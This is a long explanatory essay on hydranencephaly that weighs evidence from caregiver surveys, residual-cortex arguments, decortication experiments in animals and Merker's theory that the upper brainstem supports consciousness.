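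These answers are good evidence that most caregivers weren't inventing behaviour, but weaker evidence that they interpreted real behaviour correctly. A parent can't easily mistake a motionless arm for one rubbing a bruise, but can easily mistake a smile that happens to follow a greeting for recognition. Some questions encouraged this kind of interpretation. "Does your child know you and your immediate family members?" requires the parent to judge what is in the child's mind, and it is hard for a mother to answer no. Caregivers who said yes then had to explain how the child showed it, but those who said no were not prompted to describe what they had seen.

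About 13 of 92 caregivers said that their child spoke words and used them meaningfully, which would be astonishing in a child with no working cortex. Some of them may have heard words in babble, since the sounds that caregivers listed included syllables such as "ma-a". Others may have been right, in which case their children probably had much more cortex than the diagnosis suggests. These 13 caregivers can't account for the main result, which is that about 86 of 94 said the child knew close family. Even if all 13 were among the 86, removing them would leave 73 of 81, or 90%. The remaining caregivers may still have made milder versions of the same mistakes.

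Aleman and Merker also point out that caregivers reported good hearing and poor sight, which agrees with the medical evidence, and think it unlikely that the caregivers knew the neurological reasons. But families could easily have learned what to expect from the *Hydranencephaly Fact Sheet*, which Aleman wrote for the support group. In it, she told parents that 92% of the children could hear, that 60% could see at least some of the time and that most had a visual impairment caused by the brain. The sheet is undated, but it lists the group's oldest member as 24. If she is the same woman who was 33 in 2012, Aleman wrote it in about 2003, before the survey began. This makes the caregivers' answers less independent than they seem, though parents could easily notice for themselves that a child turns to voices and ignores toys.

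When Aleman reported earlier, informal surveys of the group in a fact sheet, she warned that the numbers "may not be a true representation". All the families had some access to a computer, most lived in the United States, and some had chosen not to answer. These are also reasons to doubt that the later sample was representative, though Aleman and Merker say they have no reason to think it wasn't. The earlier results were close to the later ones, with 57% of the children described as happy, but many of the same families may have answered both times.

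A rough calculation shows how much self-selection within the forums could matter. Suppose each caregiver came from a different family, and every family that didn't answer the question would have said their child knew nobody. The share of children who know their close family would then fall from 91% to 43% (86 out of 200), which is still many children. The calculation doesn't cover families who never found the forums.

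The survey also had no scans to rule out misdiagnosis, which is common with this condition. Correctly diagnosed cases vary too. Pavone and colleagues describe a rare form that affects only one hemisphere and sometimes has a better outlook. The support group also used the term loosely. According to the fact sheet, some members had large areas of tissue left above the brainstem, and the group counted two children whose brains were damaged after birth, since their scans looked the same as the others'. A caregiver's report could therefore be entirely accurate and still be weak evidence about life without a cortex. Scans from the caregivers of the most responsive children would have let a radiologist check how much cortex those children had.

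A comparison group would help separate what the children do from what parents tend to report. Researchers could give the same questions to parents of children whom doctors had found, over repeated visits, to be in a vegetative state from another cause. If about 90% of those parents also said their child knew the family, the figure in the 2014 survey would mostly reflect how parents answer such questions. If far fewer said so, parental optimism would be a much less likely explanation. An independent team should run the comparison, because Aleman had founded the support group and assured its members in the fact sheet that their children could have happy lives, and Merker had already published the theory that the survey seemed to confirm.

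## Could the remaining cortex explain the behaviour?

Most children with hydranencephaly keep some cortex, so their behaviour may not be evidence about life without one. A critic can accept everything that doctors and parents have reported and attribute the behaviour to the cortex that survives. On this view, when a girl with very little cortex laughs at her father's voice, her laughter doesn't show that consciousness is possible without any cortex.

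This objection doesn't require the remaining patches to be large. Merker describes operations in which the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed big pieces of cortex from epileptic patients who stayed awake and kept talking to him. Merker takes this as a sign that consciousness doesn't depend on the cortex alone, but a critic can equally conclude that part of a cortex is enough. Nobody knows how little cortex could support a feeling of pleasure or pain.

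### Which parts survive

The blood supply largely explains which parts of the cortex survive. The vertebral arteries, which supply the brainstem and cerebellum, also feed the lower inner part of the occipital lobe and the underside of the temporal lobe, so these areas are the most likely to survive if both carotid arteries fail. The review *Fetal MRI of the supratentorial brain abnormalities* includes a fetus of 31 weeks with only a small piece of the inner occipital lobe left on each side.

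Merker adds a third area, the tissue along the midline between the hemispheres, which can extend into the frontal lobe. Blood supply explains the survival of the frontal part less well, because a branch of the internal carotid normally feeds the midline of the frontal lobe. Some blood may still reach this tissue, perhaps through the small arteries that join the front and back supplies at the base of the brain.

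When cortex survives, it is often frontal. Pavone and colleagues list 22 surviving patches, of which 12 included frontal tissue, 6 included temporal tissue and only 2 included parietal tissue. The review behind these counts covered 76 patients, and Pavone and colleagues don't say whether the other 54 had no remnant or just no description of one. They report that scans often show remnants in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In healthy adults, this region and the midline frontal cortex are involved in emotion, so some children may have kept tissue that matters for pleasure and distress.

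### Does the surviving tissue work?

Some of the remaining patches of cortex are scarred, and others may be healthy but isolated. The fibres that carry visual signals from the thalamus to the occipital lobe run through white matter that hydranencephaly often destroys, so an occipital patch may receive no signals from the eyes. Merker points out that most of the connections between cortical areas are missing too. If consciousness requires many cortical areas to exchange signals, as it does in some theories, one isolated patch wouldn't be enough.

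All this makes it doubtful that the remaining patches of cortex do much, but it doesn't show that they do nothing in the children who respond. Aleman and Merker describe the residual cortex as "typically of unknown functional integrity".

Scalp recordings don't settle the matter either. Pavone and colleagues treated a three-year-old girl whose MRI showed no hemispheres but whose EEG contained slow waves and occasional abnormal bursts. These could have come from cortex too small to show on the scan or from deeper in the brain. The second is possible, since Aleman and Merker cite a 1974 report that an EEG can record seizures in hydranencephaly even when no cortical tissue remains.

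### The argument from hearing and sight

Merker's most interesting reply is that the children's senses don't match the cortex they have left. Visual cortex often survives in part, while auditory cortex rarely does. If the remnants explained what the children can do, the children should see better than they hear, but doctors and caregivers report that they hear better than they see.

Auditory cortex lies on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, and 16 of the 22 listed remnants (73%) included no temporal tissue. In the 2014 survey, 93% of caregivers said the child could hear. If those children had similar brains, at least 66% of them (93 + 73 − 100) could hear without any temporal cortex. The two groups may well differ, but the margin is wide enough that most of these children very likely respond to sound without auditory cortex.

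The brainstem can account for hearing in these children. Signals from the ears travel up through it to the inferior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to process pitch and passes signals on to the superior colliculus. Hydranencephaly usually spares this whole route. Sight is more vulnerable because the optic nerve gets blood from the anterior cerebral artery, a branch of the carotid, and may be damaged along with the hemispheres.

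The children's poor sight is much weaker evidence against the remnants, because Merker attributes it to failed optic nerves. A child whose optic nerves have failed would be blind even with a perfect visual cortex, so her blindness doesn't show that her occipital patch doesn't work. A child with healthy optic nerves, an occipital patch and no sight would be more informative. Such children may exist, since Pavone and colleagues write that the optic nerves are often spared, although they also mention reports of underdeveloped optic nerves and damaged retinas.

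Merker's argument also assumes that each remaining patch of cortex would serve its usual sense. In people blind from birth, visual cortex often responds to sound and touch. An occipital patch in a blind child with hydranencephaly might do the same and help her tell voices apart. Merker does not think such reorganisation is needed to explain the behaviour, and there is no direct evidence of it in these children, but nobody has ruled it out.

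A case outside hydranencephaly shows that a map of brain damage is an unreliable guide to a person's abilities. *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* describes a 21-year-old man who was born after strokes had destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides. His sight was very poor, but he could judge the direction of moving dots perfectly at speeds above 2 degrees per second, and he said that he could "see" fast motion. His brain had somehow compensated for the loss of an area that most people need for conscious sight. He still had the rest of his cortex, which may have made this possible, so he is not an example of vision without a cortex.

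Even if the children's hearing is entirely subcortical, that explains only how they detect sounds. Turning to a voice doesn't require knowing whose it is or being glad to hear it. A child could detect her mother's voice with her brainstem and enjoy it with a remaining patch of frontal cortex, if a working pathway connected the two, probably through the thalamus. The sensory pattern can't rule that out, so the argument from hearing and sight doesn't answer the most important part of the objection.

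### Gamper's patient

The best evidence that emotional expression doesn't depend on remnants of cortex comes from a study the Austrian neurologist Eduard Gamper published in 1926. He had taken into his care a three-month-old girl with a severe malformation of the forebrain, and he tested her reactions and filmed her. She slept and woke, yawned, sucked and smiled. She died of pneumonia after about a week, and Gamper then examined her brain in detail. According to Merker, he found no neural tissue above the thalamus, and even the thalamus was not functional.

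Leftover cortex can't explain this girl's smile. Merker concludes that the human brainstem contains mechanisms for the specifically human smile, which differs from that of our closest ape relatives. That seems right, at least for a baby. Extending the conclusion to the older children who laugh at a familiar game is a bigger step, because the cortex of any three-month-old is immature and a smile at that age may depend on it very little. Gamper also had only a week with the girl, away from her mother, so he had little chance to learn whether she treated familiar people differently.

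The other patient with good anatomical evidence had no cortex at autopsy. Deiker and Bruno had used touch to increase this patient's blinking. The patient lived to 19, which removes the worry about age, but a change in blink rate is a very simple kind of learning. The more impressive reports, of children who recognise relatives or expect a favourite video, do not include autopsies. Nobody has yet documented both rich behaviour and a complete absence of cortex in the same person.

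### The thalamus and basal ganglia

Gamper's patient was unusual in having no working thalamus. Pavone and colleagues report that in hydranencephaly the thalamus and the striatum usually have a normal microscopic structure. The striatum is the main input region of the basal ganglia. This makes Merker's claim harder to test. Because he counts much of the thalamus as "cortex", a child who has lost the folded outer layer but kept her thalamus still has some "cortex" in his sense. She has also kept her basal ganglia, which fall outside both his "cortex" and his "brainstem".

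If such a child has experiences, then experience doesn't need a cerebral cortex in the ordinary sense. That wouldn't show that the upper brainstem can support experience by itself, because the thalamus or basal ganglia might also be essential. Learning, for example, may depend on them. Merker cites a long series of experiments in which the psychologist Thompson and colleagues looked for brain structures that rats needed for every test in a varied set of learning tests. They identified the basal ganglia and part of the thalamus, as well as the superior colliculus and other parts of the brainstem. A child who learns to switch on a toy may be using all of these.

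On the other hand, a thalamus may be of little use without a cortex, because much of its output normally goes there and nerve cells often wither when they lose their targets. Researchers would need a responsive child with no working thalamus to find out whether the upper brainstem is enough. Wijerathne and colleagues described a girl whose scan showed no thalamus, but her case can't answer the question. She was seriously ill throughout her short life, starting with intensive care at birth for trouble breathing, and her parents declined an autopsy.

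### People wrongly said to have no brain

Popular accounts often describe adults with hydrocephalus, like the man who was active in a band and a choir, as having almost no brain. Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson (2017) review many such cases in *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning*. The most famous is that of a mathematics student with an IQ of 130, scanned by the paediatrician John Lorber and described in a 1980 *Science* article as having "virtually no brain". Lorber later helped to estimate the student's brain volume at 56% of normal. The hemispheres had probably lost more than that figure suggests, because the estimate also included some deeper structures, but a great deal of brain was left.

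Geometry helps to explain the mistake, because someone who judges by a single slice will underestimate the tissue. In a hollow ball whose wall is a tenth as thick as the ball's radius, the wall takes up 27% (1 − 0.9³) of the volume but only 19% (1 − 0.9²) of a slice through the middle. Hydrocephalus also tends to enlarge the head, so a layer of the same thickness covers a larger area and contains more tissue.

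Repetition has made these cases seem more numerous than they are. Nahm and colleagues found at least four publications that cited a 2012 paper as a second recent example of normal intelligence with severe hydrocephalus. The journal retracted that paper because it seemed to describe the same man as a 2007 report. The online essay *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* rejects the broader claim that people often keep normal intelligence after losing 95% of their brain.

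People missing one hemisphere are a different group again, because they still have a whole hemisphere of cortex. Nahm and colleagues mention a ten-year-old girl who had no right hemisphere but went to a regular school, roller-skated and rode a bicycle. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a review of one-sided hydranencephaly, confirms that many patients with the condition do fairly well.

If anything, both groups support the critic's case. They show that a reduced or rearranged cortex can do far more than its size would suggest, so perhaps a small remnant can too. But the comparison is loose, because half a cortex is much more than a few islands of it. Bower estimated that the children in Florida were missing roughly 80% of the brain, but we can't infer from this how much cortex they had. The hemispheres make up about 80% of a normal brain, so the estimate is consistent with having no cortex, but it is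 too rough to rule out a sizeable patch.

Confusion between hydranencephaly and extreme hydrocephalus has also reached the medical literature on consciousness. In 1965 Lorber reported a boy who seemed to have hydranencephaly but was doing inexplicably well. He turned out to have extreme hydrocephalus. After he received a shunt, his right hemisphere recovered fully, though his IQ was only 66. According to Nahm and colleagues, Shewmon and colleagues seem not to have known about this correction when they referred to the case in 1999. The case shows that even a specialist could mistake a compressed cortex for a missing one, though it doesn't undermine the diagnoses of the four patients Shewmon and colleagues described themselves.

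### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers would need to study behaviour and anatomy in the same child. They could begin with a child who reliably distinguishes her mother's recorded voice from a stranger's in a blind test. If she has a shunt, they should scan her after it has had time to work, because a scan from the first weeks of life can show a much thinner layer of brain tissue than she later has. Lorber followed 54 infants with hydrocephalus whose layer of brain tissue was at most 10 millimetres thick, and in 21 of them the brain recovered completely after shunting.

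Diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, could show whether any surviving patch is still connected to the thalamus. Functional MRI and a dense array of scalp electrodes could show whether the patch responds to the mother's voice. The study of the man who could see fast motion used anatomical scans, functional scans and high-resolution EEG to confirm that his primary visual cortex was missing.

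These methods would be harder to use in hydranencephaly. A child has to lie still in the scanner, but sedation could abolish the response researchers are looking for. Functional MRI also relies on changes in blood flow, which may be abnormal in a brain with damaged arteries. If a patch of cortex showed no response, that would therefore be weak evidence that it never works. If it did respond, that would strengthen the objection, but the activity might contribute nothing to the child's behaviour.

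If a comparison of many children showed that those with more connected cortex were consistently more responsive, this would suggest that the remaining cortex is important to their behaviour. Researchers would also have to measure how well each child's brainstem worked, because a milder injury may spare more of both the cortex and the brainstem.

An autopsy could give the clearest answer. *A forensic case of hydranencephaly in a preterm neonate* describes a thorough one, which combined two kinds of scan with dissection and microscopic examination, but that boy had lived for only a few hours. If a family agreed to the same examination for a child who had passed the voice test, and the pathologist found no living cortical neurons, the remaining cortex could not explain how she knew her mother's voice. One such case would be enough to refute the objection for that ability.

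## What can animals do after the cortex is removed?

Experimenters can study an animal's behaviour for months after surgery and then examine its brain to see how much cortex was left. Nobody has yet done this with a responsive child. Experimenters also choose the animal's age at surgery and can compare it with healthy animals of the same age. In hydranencephaly, the timing and extent of the damage are usually uncertain.

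When the cortex is removed, the structures below it lose their connections with it and also deteriorate (Coppola, 2023, *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*). A decorticate animal may therefore do less than these structures could support if they were healthy, so its abilities are best read as a minimum estimate of what is possible without a cortex.

### Dogs and cats

In 1892 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz described the first famous experiments of this kind, on dogs whose cerebral hemispheres he had removed in several operations. One dog lived for about a year and a half. It slept and woke, walked about, ate when food was within reach of its mouth, and growled and snapped when people handled it, but it never learned to recognise the people who fed it. Goltz's operations also damaged structures beneath the cortex, so the loss of cortex may not account for everything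 the dog couldn't do.

Coppola lists what later experimenters saw in animals that lost the cortex as adults. The animals showed fear, anger, restlessness and curiosity, and some sought human company, but according to most reports they no longer expressed joy. The children, by contrast, often smile and laugh. Perhaps dogs and cats depend more on the cortex to express pleasure than humans do, or perhaps a brain that loses its cortex in adulthood works differently from one that developed without it.

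In *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012), the psychologist Mark Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp make the stronger claim that decorticate animals are "actually more emotional than normal". That fits the reports of rage, which can be stronger than in healthy animals, but not the reports that joy is missing. And an animal that attacks at a light touch may have lost restraint without feeling any angrier.

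In the 1970s a Swedish team removed the cortex from both sides of the brain in newborn kittens and followed them into adulthood. The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately, and used sight and touch to find their way around. The females mated and cared for their young. Two cats learned to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze by telling visual cues apart, which requires more than turning towards a light.

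Coppola adds that decorticate kittens were indistinguishable from other kittens in their first month. Differences then appeared, mostly in social behaviour, and grew with time. As in babies with hydranencephaly, early behaviour is a poor predictor of how much the loss of cortex will affect later behaviour.

### Rats

Most of the evidence comes from rats, largely from experiments of the 1960s to 1980s that the neuroscientist Ian Whishaw reviewed in 1990. Relying on that review, Merker writes that a casual observer would notice nothing grossly wrong with a decorticate rat in an ordinary cage, though an experienced observer could pick it out by its posture and movements. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* draws on the same review and also lists what the rats lose. The table combines Merker's and Shiller's accounts.

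| Behaviour | What remains | What is lost or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Standing, climbing, swimming, hanging from bars | Control of the tongue and jaws, some skilled movements |
| Feeding | Eating | Hoarding food |
| Grooming | Grooming | Some of the normal postures |
| Mating | Both sexes can mate with healthy partners | Some parts of the normal sequence |
| Care of the young | Mothers can raise pups to maturity | Quality of care |
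| Learning | Simple associations, finding the way by landmarks | Complex tasks, abstract reasoning about places |

Some entries in the middle column are stronger evidence of experience than others. Carter, Witt and colleagues (1982), in *Neonatal decortication and adult female sexual behavior*, tested female rats decorticated as newborns. They measured lordosis, the arched posture that lets a male mate. Given a low dose of oestrogen over six days, decorticate females adopted it less than healthy ones did. Adding progesterone made it much more likely, though still less likely than in healthy females. A posture that depends so closely on hormones may be largely a reflex, so its survival is weak evidence that the rat feels anything.

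Avoiding pain seems more relevant, but Shiller knows of only one experiment on it, which Bryan Kolb and Whishaw published in 1981. Their decorticate rats quickly learned to avoid a source of electric shocks. Healthy rats also buried the source in sawdust, but the decorticate rats did not, perhaps because they moved too clumsily. Learning to stay away requires more than a reflex to pull back a paw, since the rat has to act before the next shock comes.

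This result is hard to reconcile with other experiments, in which damage to one area of cortex made mammals react less to pain. It is odd that losing part of the cortex should reduce these reactions more than losing all of it. Merker explains a similar puzzle in vision by proposing that partial damage can upset the balance between the cortex and the midbrain. Shiller finds this plausible, but the mismatch makes him somewhat wary of the decortication studies. He adds that neuroscientists now seldom discuss these studies, although he has never seen anyone challenge their findings.

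In a more recent experiment, researchers removed only the motor cortex of rats, the part most involved in controlling movement. The rats had learned by trial and error to press a lever in a precisely timed pattern for a drop of water, and each had developed its own routine. Videos published with Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) show the same routines on the first day of training after the operation. The researchers reported in their scientific paper that rats without a motor cortex could not learn the routine. The brain below the cortex can therefore carry out some skills that it needs the cortex to learn. A child who never had a working cortex would lack that help with learning, so she might do less than an animal that lost its cortex after years of learning.

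### Play

Play is relevant to the children because their parents often describe laughter during games. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex from newborn rats and watched them play-fight as juveniles. A common measure of rat play is pinning, in which one rat holds another on its back. Pairs of decorticate rats pinned each other about half as often as healthy pairs did, and for less time.

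On other measures, decorticate rats played normally. Their play was as vigorous overall as that of healthy rats, as measured by a platform that recorded movement, and they invited others to play as much. The number of pins was also normal when a decorticate rat played with a healthy one. The experimenters concluded that the rats were still motivated to play and that clumsiness and reduced sensitivity to touch may explain why pinning fell.

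A further result supports the explanation from touch. Rats that had lost only the parietal cortex, which processes touch, pinned each other 65% less often but touched each other's backs about as much as before. Numbing the skin of their backs stopped the pinning completely, whereas healthy rats with numbed backs still pinned each other sometimes. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw, in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, give another reason not to equate pinning with wanting to play. A pin happens only when the rat under attack defends itself in particular ways, so a rat that defends itself differently will be in fewer pins, however much it wants to play.

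These experiments make it more believable that a child without a cortex could seek out and sustain a game. Mixed pairs also had a normal number of pins, which suggests that a capable partner can make up for some of what the other lacks, as a parent may do when building up a game with a child. But "play motivation" here means how often a rat starts or invites play, which leaves open whether the rat enjoys it.

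### Removing more than the cortex

Decorticate rats keep the basal ganglia, and Merker accepts that some of their behaviour depends on these. Operations that remove more of the brain help show which remaining structures matter. Grill and Norgren, in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, compared 12 healthy rats with 10 decerebrate rats, in which a cut separated the brainstem from everything in front of it. The decerebrate rats groomed themselves but otherwise did nothing spontaneously. If someone pinched their tails or squirted water on them, they ran, jumped and climbed with good coordination.

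Decorticate rats explore, find food and approach other rats without prompting, while decerebrate animals stay still. The difference must come from structures between the decerebrating cut and the cortex. These include the hypothalamus, which belongs to Merker's "upper brainstem", and the basal ganglia, which don't. Experiments on cats suggest that the hypothalamus is especially important for anger. Cats that have lost everything in front of it can still show a full display of rage, according to Coppola, but decerebrate cats can't.

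Although very little of their brain was still connected and they never moved about on their own, the decerebrate rats also accepted or rejected tastes much as healthy rats did. Anyone who takes such reactions as signs of pleasure or disgust must either explain why an animal with so little working brain would feel them or accept that the reactions can occur without feeling.

### Age at surgery

A brainstem that develops without a cortex might take over some of the cortex's work. Experiments on adult animals can test whether the brainstem must develop without a cortex to do this. Kolb and Whishaw found "comparable functional losses" in rats that had lost the cortex in infancy and rats that had lost it in adulthood. Coppola reports similar results for cats, although those operated on as adults had poorer sight.

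Rats that lose the cortex as newborns later do better on several kinds of behaviour, including care of their young, than rats that lose it as adults. But when the damage covers only part of a rat's cortex, an injury in the first days of life can do more harm than the same injury in adulthood.

According to Shiller, Whishaw was clear that many basic abilities return within hours of the operation, although rats improve further as they relearn how to cope. A few hours is too short for the brainstem to grow a replacement for the cortex, so the circuits for walking, eating and orienting must already exist before the operation, at least in rats.

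### Monkeys and humans

Rats and cats may be poor models for a child, because primates rely on the cortex for much more. Shiller estimates that a rat loses about 40% of its brain when its cortex is removed, including tissue that wastes away later. In a human, the hemispheres make up about twice that share.

Very few experimenters have removed the whole cortex from a monkey, and the animals seldom lived long enough to recover. Coppola describes a 1914 study in which Karplus and Kreidl removed one hemisphere and then the other. Seven monkeys lived for more than a day after the second operation, but only one substantially recovered. Some had small remnants of cortex at autopsy, and at least one had also lost part of the basal ganglia.

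Even so, one of these monkeys took off a cotton bandage and pulled itself up by the bars of its cage. Another, which lived for 26 days before dying of dysentery, walked, hopped, scratched itself and startled at the call of another monkey. Several cried out as if in pain, but often without changing their facial expression. Karplus and Kreidl declined to draw conclusions about what a decorticate monkey can do, because none had recovered as far as it might have.

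In one later study, Margaret Kennard's decorticate monkeys startled at sounds, and two that had lost the cortex as infants cried appropriately when hurt, but they too died soon afterwards. In another, Travis and Woolsey removed the cortex of two adult macaques in a series of operations. One needed help to get up, while the other got up by itself and walked somewhat cautiously because it was blind. Coppola thinks these cases give reason to doubt that an adult primate without a cortex must be unconscious. That is fair, but the animals were too few and too sick to support a much stronger conclusion.

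Humans without a cortex are much more disabled than rats without one, which can climb and swim. Pavone and colleagues described a three-year-old girl whose MRI showed no cerebral hemispheres. Her doctors told Coppola, who had written to them, that she laughed, cried, recognised her mother's voice and played with her, but couldn't walk without support. Their account is informal, and the evidence that her hemispheres were missing comes from a scan. Adults who lose most of the cortex are usually even more disabled, but their injuries rarely leave the rest of the brain intact.

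Part of the difference may be in movement. If primates rely more on the cortex to control their limbs, a monkey or child without one will do less, regardless of what they feel. The animal experiments are least helpful on recognising familiar people, which is the ability that matters most in the children. Goltz's dog never learned to recognise its keepers, and the decorticate cats' clearest problems were in social behaviour.

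### Shiller's dilemma

Shiller argues that if human experience depends on the cortex, the rat experiments leave two possibilities. Either rats don't guide this behaviour by conscious experience as people do, or they do, but different parts of the brain produce that experience. Merker avoids this choice by holding that the upper brainstem supports experience in both species, but Shiller thinks this view needs far more evidence than Merker provides.

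If rats have no experience even with the cortex intact, then consciousness is rarer among animals than many people believe. If the midbrain produces experience in rats, then fish and reptiles, which have similar midbrains, are more likely to be conscious too. Shiller concludes that the experiments count against the view that mammals are generally conscious and other vertebrates are not.

A reader of Shiller's essay pointed out a gap in this argument. Healthy rats might have experiences that depend on the cortex, and decorticate rats might behave in much the same way without having those experiences. Another reader compared this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see an object but make good guesses about it. Shiller replied that nobody uses blindsight to walk into a kitchen and fetch a glass of water, whereas decorticate rats manage tasks of about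 that difficulty. He also asked what experience would do for a healthy rat if the rat could find food and avoid shocks without it. One answer, which he partly accepts, is that experience might help with complex planning, and decorticate rats do badly at complex tasks.

None of these possibilities would settle whether the children feel anything. If rats play and avoid shocks without experience, a child's smile is weaker evidence of pleasure. The child might still feel pleasure, though, because humans could rely on experience where rats don't. If rats feel with the midbrain, the human midbrain may still have lost that ability as the cortex expanded. Shiller also considers that humans may have kept some experience in the midbrain as well as in the cortex. A child could then have experiences of a kind that healthy adults also have but can't notice or report.

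Shiller's argument also can't be used to dismiss the children, because it assumes that human experience needs a cortex. He writes that a human without one is for the most part "a living body with no mind". When a reader mentioned the children Merker had met, Shiller said he remembered the case as very unconvincing, and noted that such children can't walk into a kitchen and get a snack. But stiff limbs and poor sight would be enough to prevent that. If even one child without any working cortex feels pleasure or pain, the assumption is false, and the rats no longer pose a dilemma.

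## How could a brainstem support experience without a cortex?

If a child without a cortex feels pleasure, some other part of her brain must make the feeling possible. Merker proposes the upper brainstem, and his argument starts with mid-twentieth-century epilepsy surgery.

### Penfield and Jasper's central system

Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reviewed 750 of these operations on awake patients in a 1954 book. According to Merker, they first stimulated the exposed cortex with a weak current to find the areas they had to spare, then removed tissue that was causing seizures. The patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information but remained conscious, even while the surgeon was cutting.

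The psychologist Robert Glassman, in a commentary printed with Merker's article, suggests that the remaining cortex may have compensated. He compares this to the dopamine system in Parkinson's disease, where few symptoms may appear until about 80% of certain nerve endings are lost.

Penfield and Jasper also had evidence from absence seizures, during which a person stares blankly for a few seconds, stops responding, then carries on with no memory of the gap. Abnormal waves appear on both sides of the brain at once, about three times a second. Penfield and Jasper accidentally triggered every other kind of seizure by stimulating the cortex, but never one with this complete electrical pattern. Jasper had produced the pattern in cats by stimulating the middle of the thalamus. Penfield and Jasper inferred that the seizures start in a central system linked to both hemispheres, which they called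 the centrencephalic system. It probably included the core of the midbrain and parts of the thalamus. In their view, it brings together the work of different cortical areas and is essential for consciousness and voluntary action.

They denied that this system worked independently of the cortex, writing that it functions normally "only by means of employment of various cortical areas". In their theory, the brainstem is therefore necessary for consciousness, but only Merker claims that it may be enough.

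The argument from seizures has also weakened. Anton Coenen, who studies sleep and epilepsy, notes in his commentary that recent research gives the cortex a prominent role in absence seizures. Merker accepts that later work has qualified the original account, but says the evidence for upper brainstem involvement has held up. The dispute affects the children because Merker counts their absence seizures as evidence that they are otherwise conscious. Doctors identify these seizures by an EEG wave pattern that cortical neurons produce, so if a parent sees a lapse in responsiveness in a child with no cortex, an EEG can't confirm what kind of seizure it is. If an EEG does show the full pattern, the child probably has some working cortex.

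### Merker's account of the midbrain

Merker starts from a problem that any moving animal faces. The animal has to decide what it needs most, which object to deal with and what to do with its body, and the best answer to each question depends on the other two. Suppose an animal's hunger scores 6 and its thirst 5. Food is five steps away, water is one step away, and each step subtracts a point. An animal that considers only its needs will go for the food and gain 1 point (6 − 5), while one that also considers distance will drink first and gain 4 (5 − 1). Merker calls this three-way dependence the "selection triangle", and he proposes that the midbrain evolved to exploit it.

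The superior colliculus represents targets in layered maps of the space around the animal, lined up so that a flash and a sound from the same place activate matching spots. The hypothalamus sends the colliculus signals about the animal's needs, both directly and through the periaqueductal grey, a region around the fluid channel in the middle of the midbrain. The periaqueductal grey helps produce defence, attack, sexual behaviour, cries and reactions to pain, and stimulating it in conscious people evokes powerful emotions. The basal ganglia send information about possible actions through the substantia nigra, another midbrain region. All these signals meet in the deeper layers of the colliculus and the grey matter just beneath them.

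One corner of the triangle therefore depends on the basal ganglia, which lie outside the upper brainstem. Most children with hydranencephaly still have basal ganglia, but Gamper's patient, who had no neural tissue above the thalamus, presumably did not. Her midbrain would then have lacked one of the three kinds of information that Merker's theory requires.

The three kinds of information come in different formats, and movement makes them harder to combine. When the eyes move left, the image of a chair slides across the retina even though the chair hasn't moved. Merker thinks the midbrain corrects for such movements and builds a single model of a movable body inside a stable world. Feelings bias the model towards whatever the body needs. He calls the model a simulation, but he doesn't mean imagination or planning. In his theory, the body and world that we experience are the body and world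 in the model. The subject is at the model's centre, the point from which directions are measured. In humans, experiments on perceived direction place this point behind the bridge of the nose.

He uses breathing to explain why only some bodily states enter the model. The brainstem normally adjusts breathing without our noticing, but if the levels of oxygen or carbon dioxide in the blood go badly wrong, we suddenly feel that we are suffocating. The body can't solve the problem by itself, so we have to act, for example by clearing the airway or climbing out of a pit. The need now affects the choice of target and action, so it becomes conscious.

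Merker also suggests that the zona incerta settles the final competition over what to do next. By his count, it has direct links with about 50 other structures. Two-way links between a hub and 50 structures require 100 connections, while linking every structure to every other would take 2,450 (50 × 49). The hub is therefore an efficient place to compare rival demands. But rats with damage to the zona incerta show no obvious deficits. Merker expects the damage to make their choices slightly worse, which would be hard to detect. He admits that parts of this proposal are speculative.

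Merker's argument for placing the decision so low in the brain relies on a bottleneck. The nerve cells that drive the muscles all lie in the midbrain or further down, so anything the forebrain contributes to behaviour has to pass through the narrow junction above the midbrain. The junction is therefore a convenient place to reduce many possible actions to one, but this doesn't show that the decision happens there. Some fibres from the motor cortex run straight through to the spinal cord, though Merker replies that these are only one of many influences on movement. Glassman adds that people often think without moving, and a bottleneck for movement doesn't obviously explain how one thought gives way to the next.

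### A child turning to a familiar voice

Suppose a girl with hydranencephaly is lying on a mat when her father speaks on her left. Signals from her ears reach the superior colliculus, where they mark a place to her left. A lamp on her right and a tight strap on her leg compete for her attention. She has eaten, so the hypothalamus doesn't signal a more urgent need. The substantia nigra, which normally inhibits the colliculus, stops inhibiting the part that represents the left, and her eyes and head turn. The periaqueductal grey and circuits below it help produce her smile. If Merker is right, she experiences all this as one pleasant event on her left.

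The hardest step to explain is how she recognizes the voice. This may depend on learning in the basal ganglia and thalamus. In his commentary, the psychologist Carroll Izard points out that three-day-old babies can tell their mother's voice from another woman's and will work to hear it, although their cortex is very immature. This makes recognition without much cortex more plausible. But an immature cortex may already help with voices, so this doesn't show that a child could recognize a voice with no cortex at all.

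### The Sprague effect

An experiment that James Sprague published in 1966 shows how damage to the cortex can disable a healthy part of the midbrain. He removed the visual areas at the back of one hemisphere in cats. The cats then ignored everything on the opposite side and seemed permanently blind there. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the uninjured side of the brain, they began to notice things again on the side they had ignored. Cutting a small bundle of fibres between the two colliculi had the same effect.

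The first operation deprives the colliculus on the injured side of its usual input from the cortex, while inhibition continues to reach it, including some from the opposite substantia nigra. The second operation removes part of that inhibition, and the colliculus starts working again. Other experimenters later got a similar result by cooling parts of the cat's brain to switch them off temporarily. Merker also cites a human patient whose neglect of one side, caused by damage to the frontal cortex, improved after midbrain damage.

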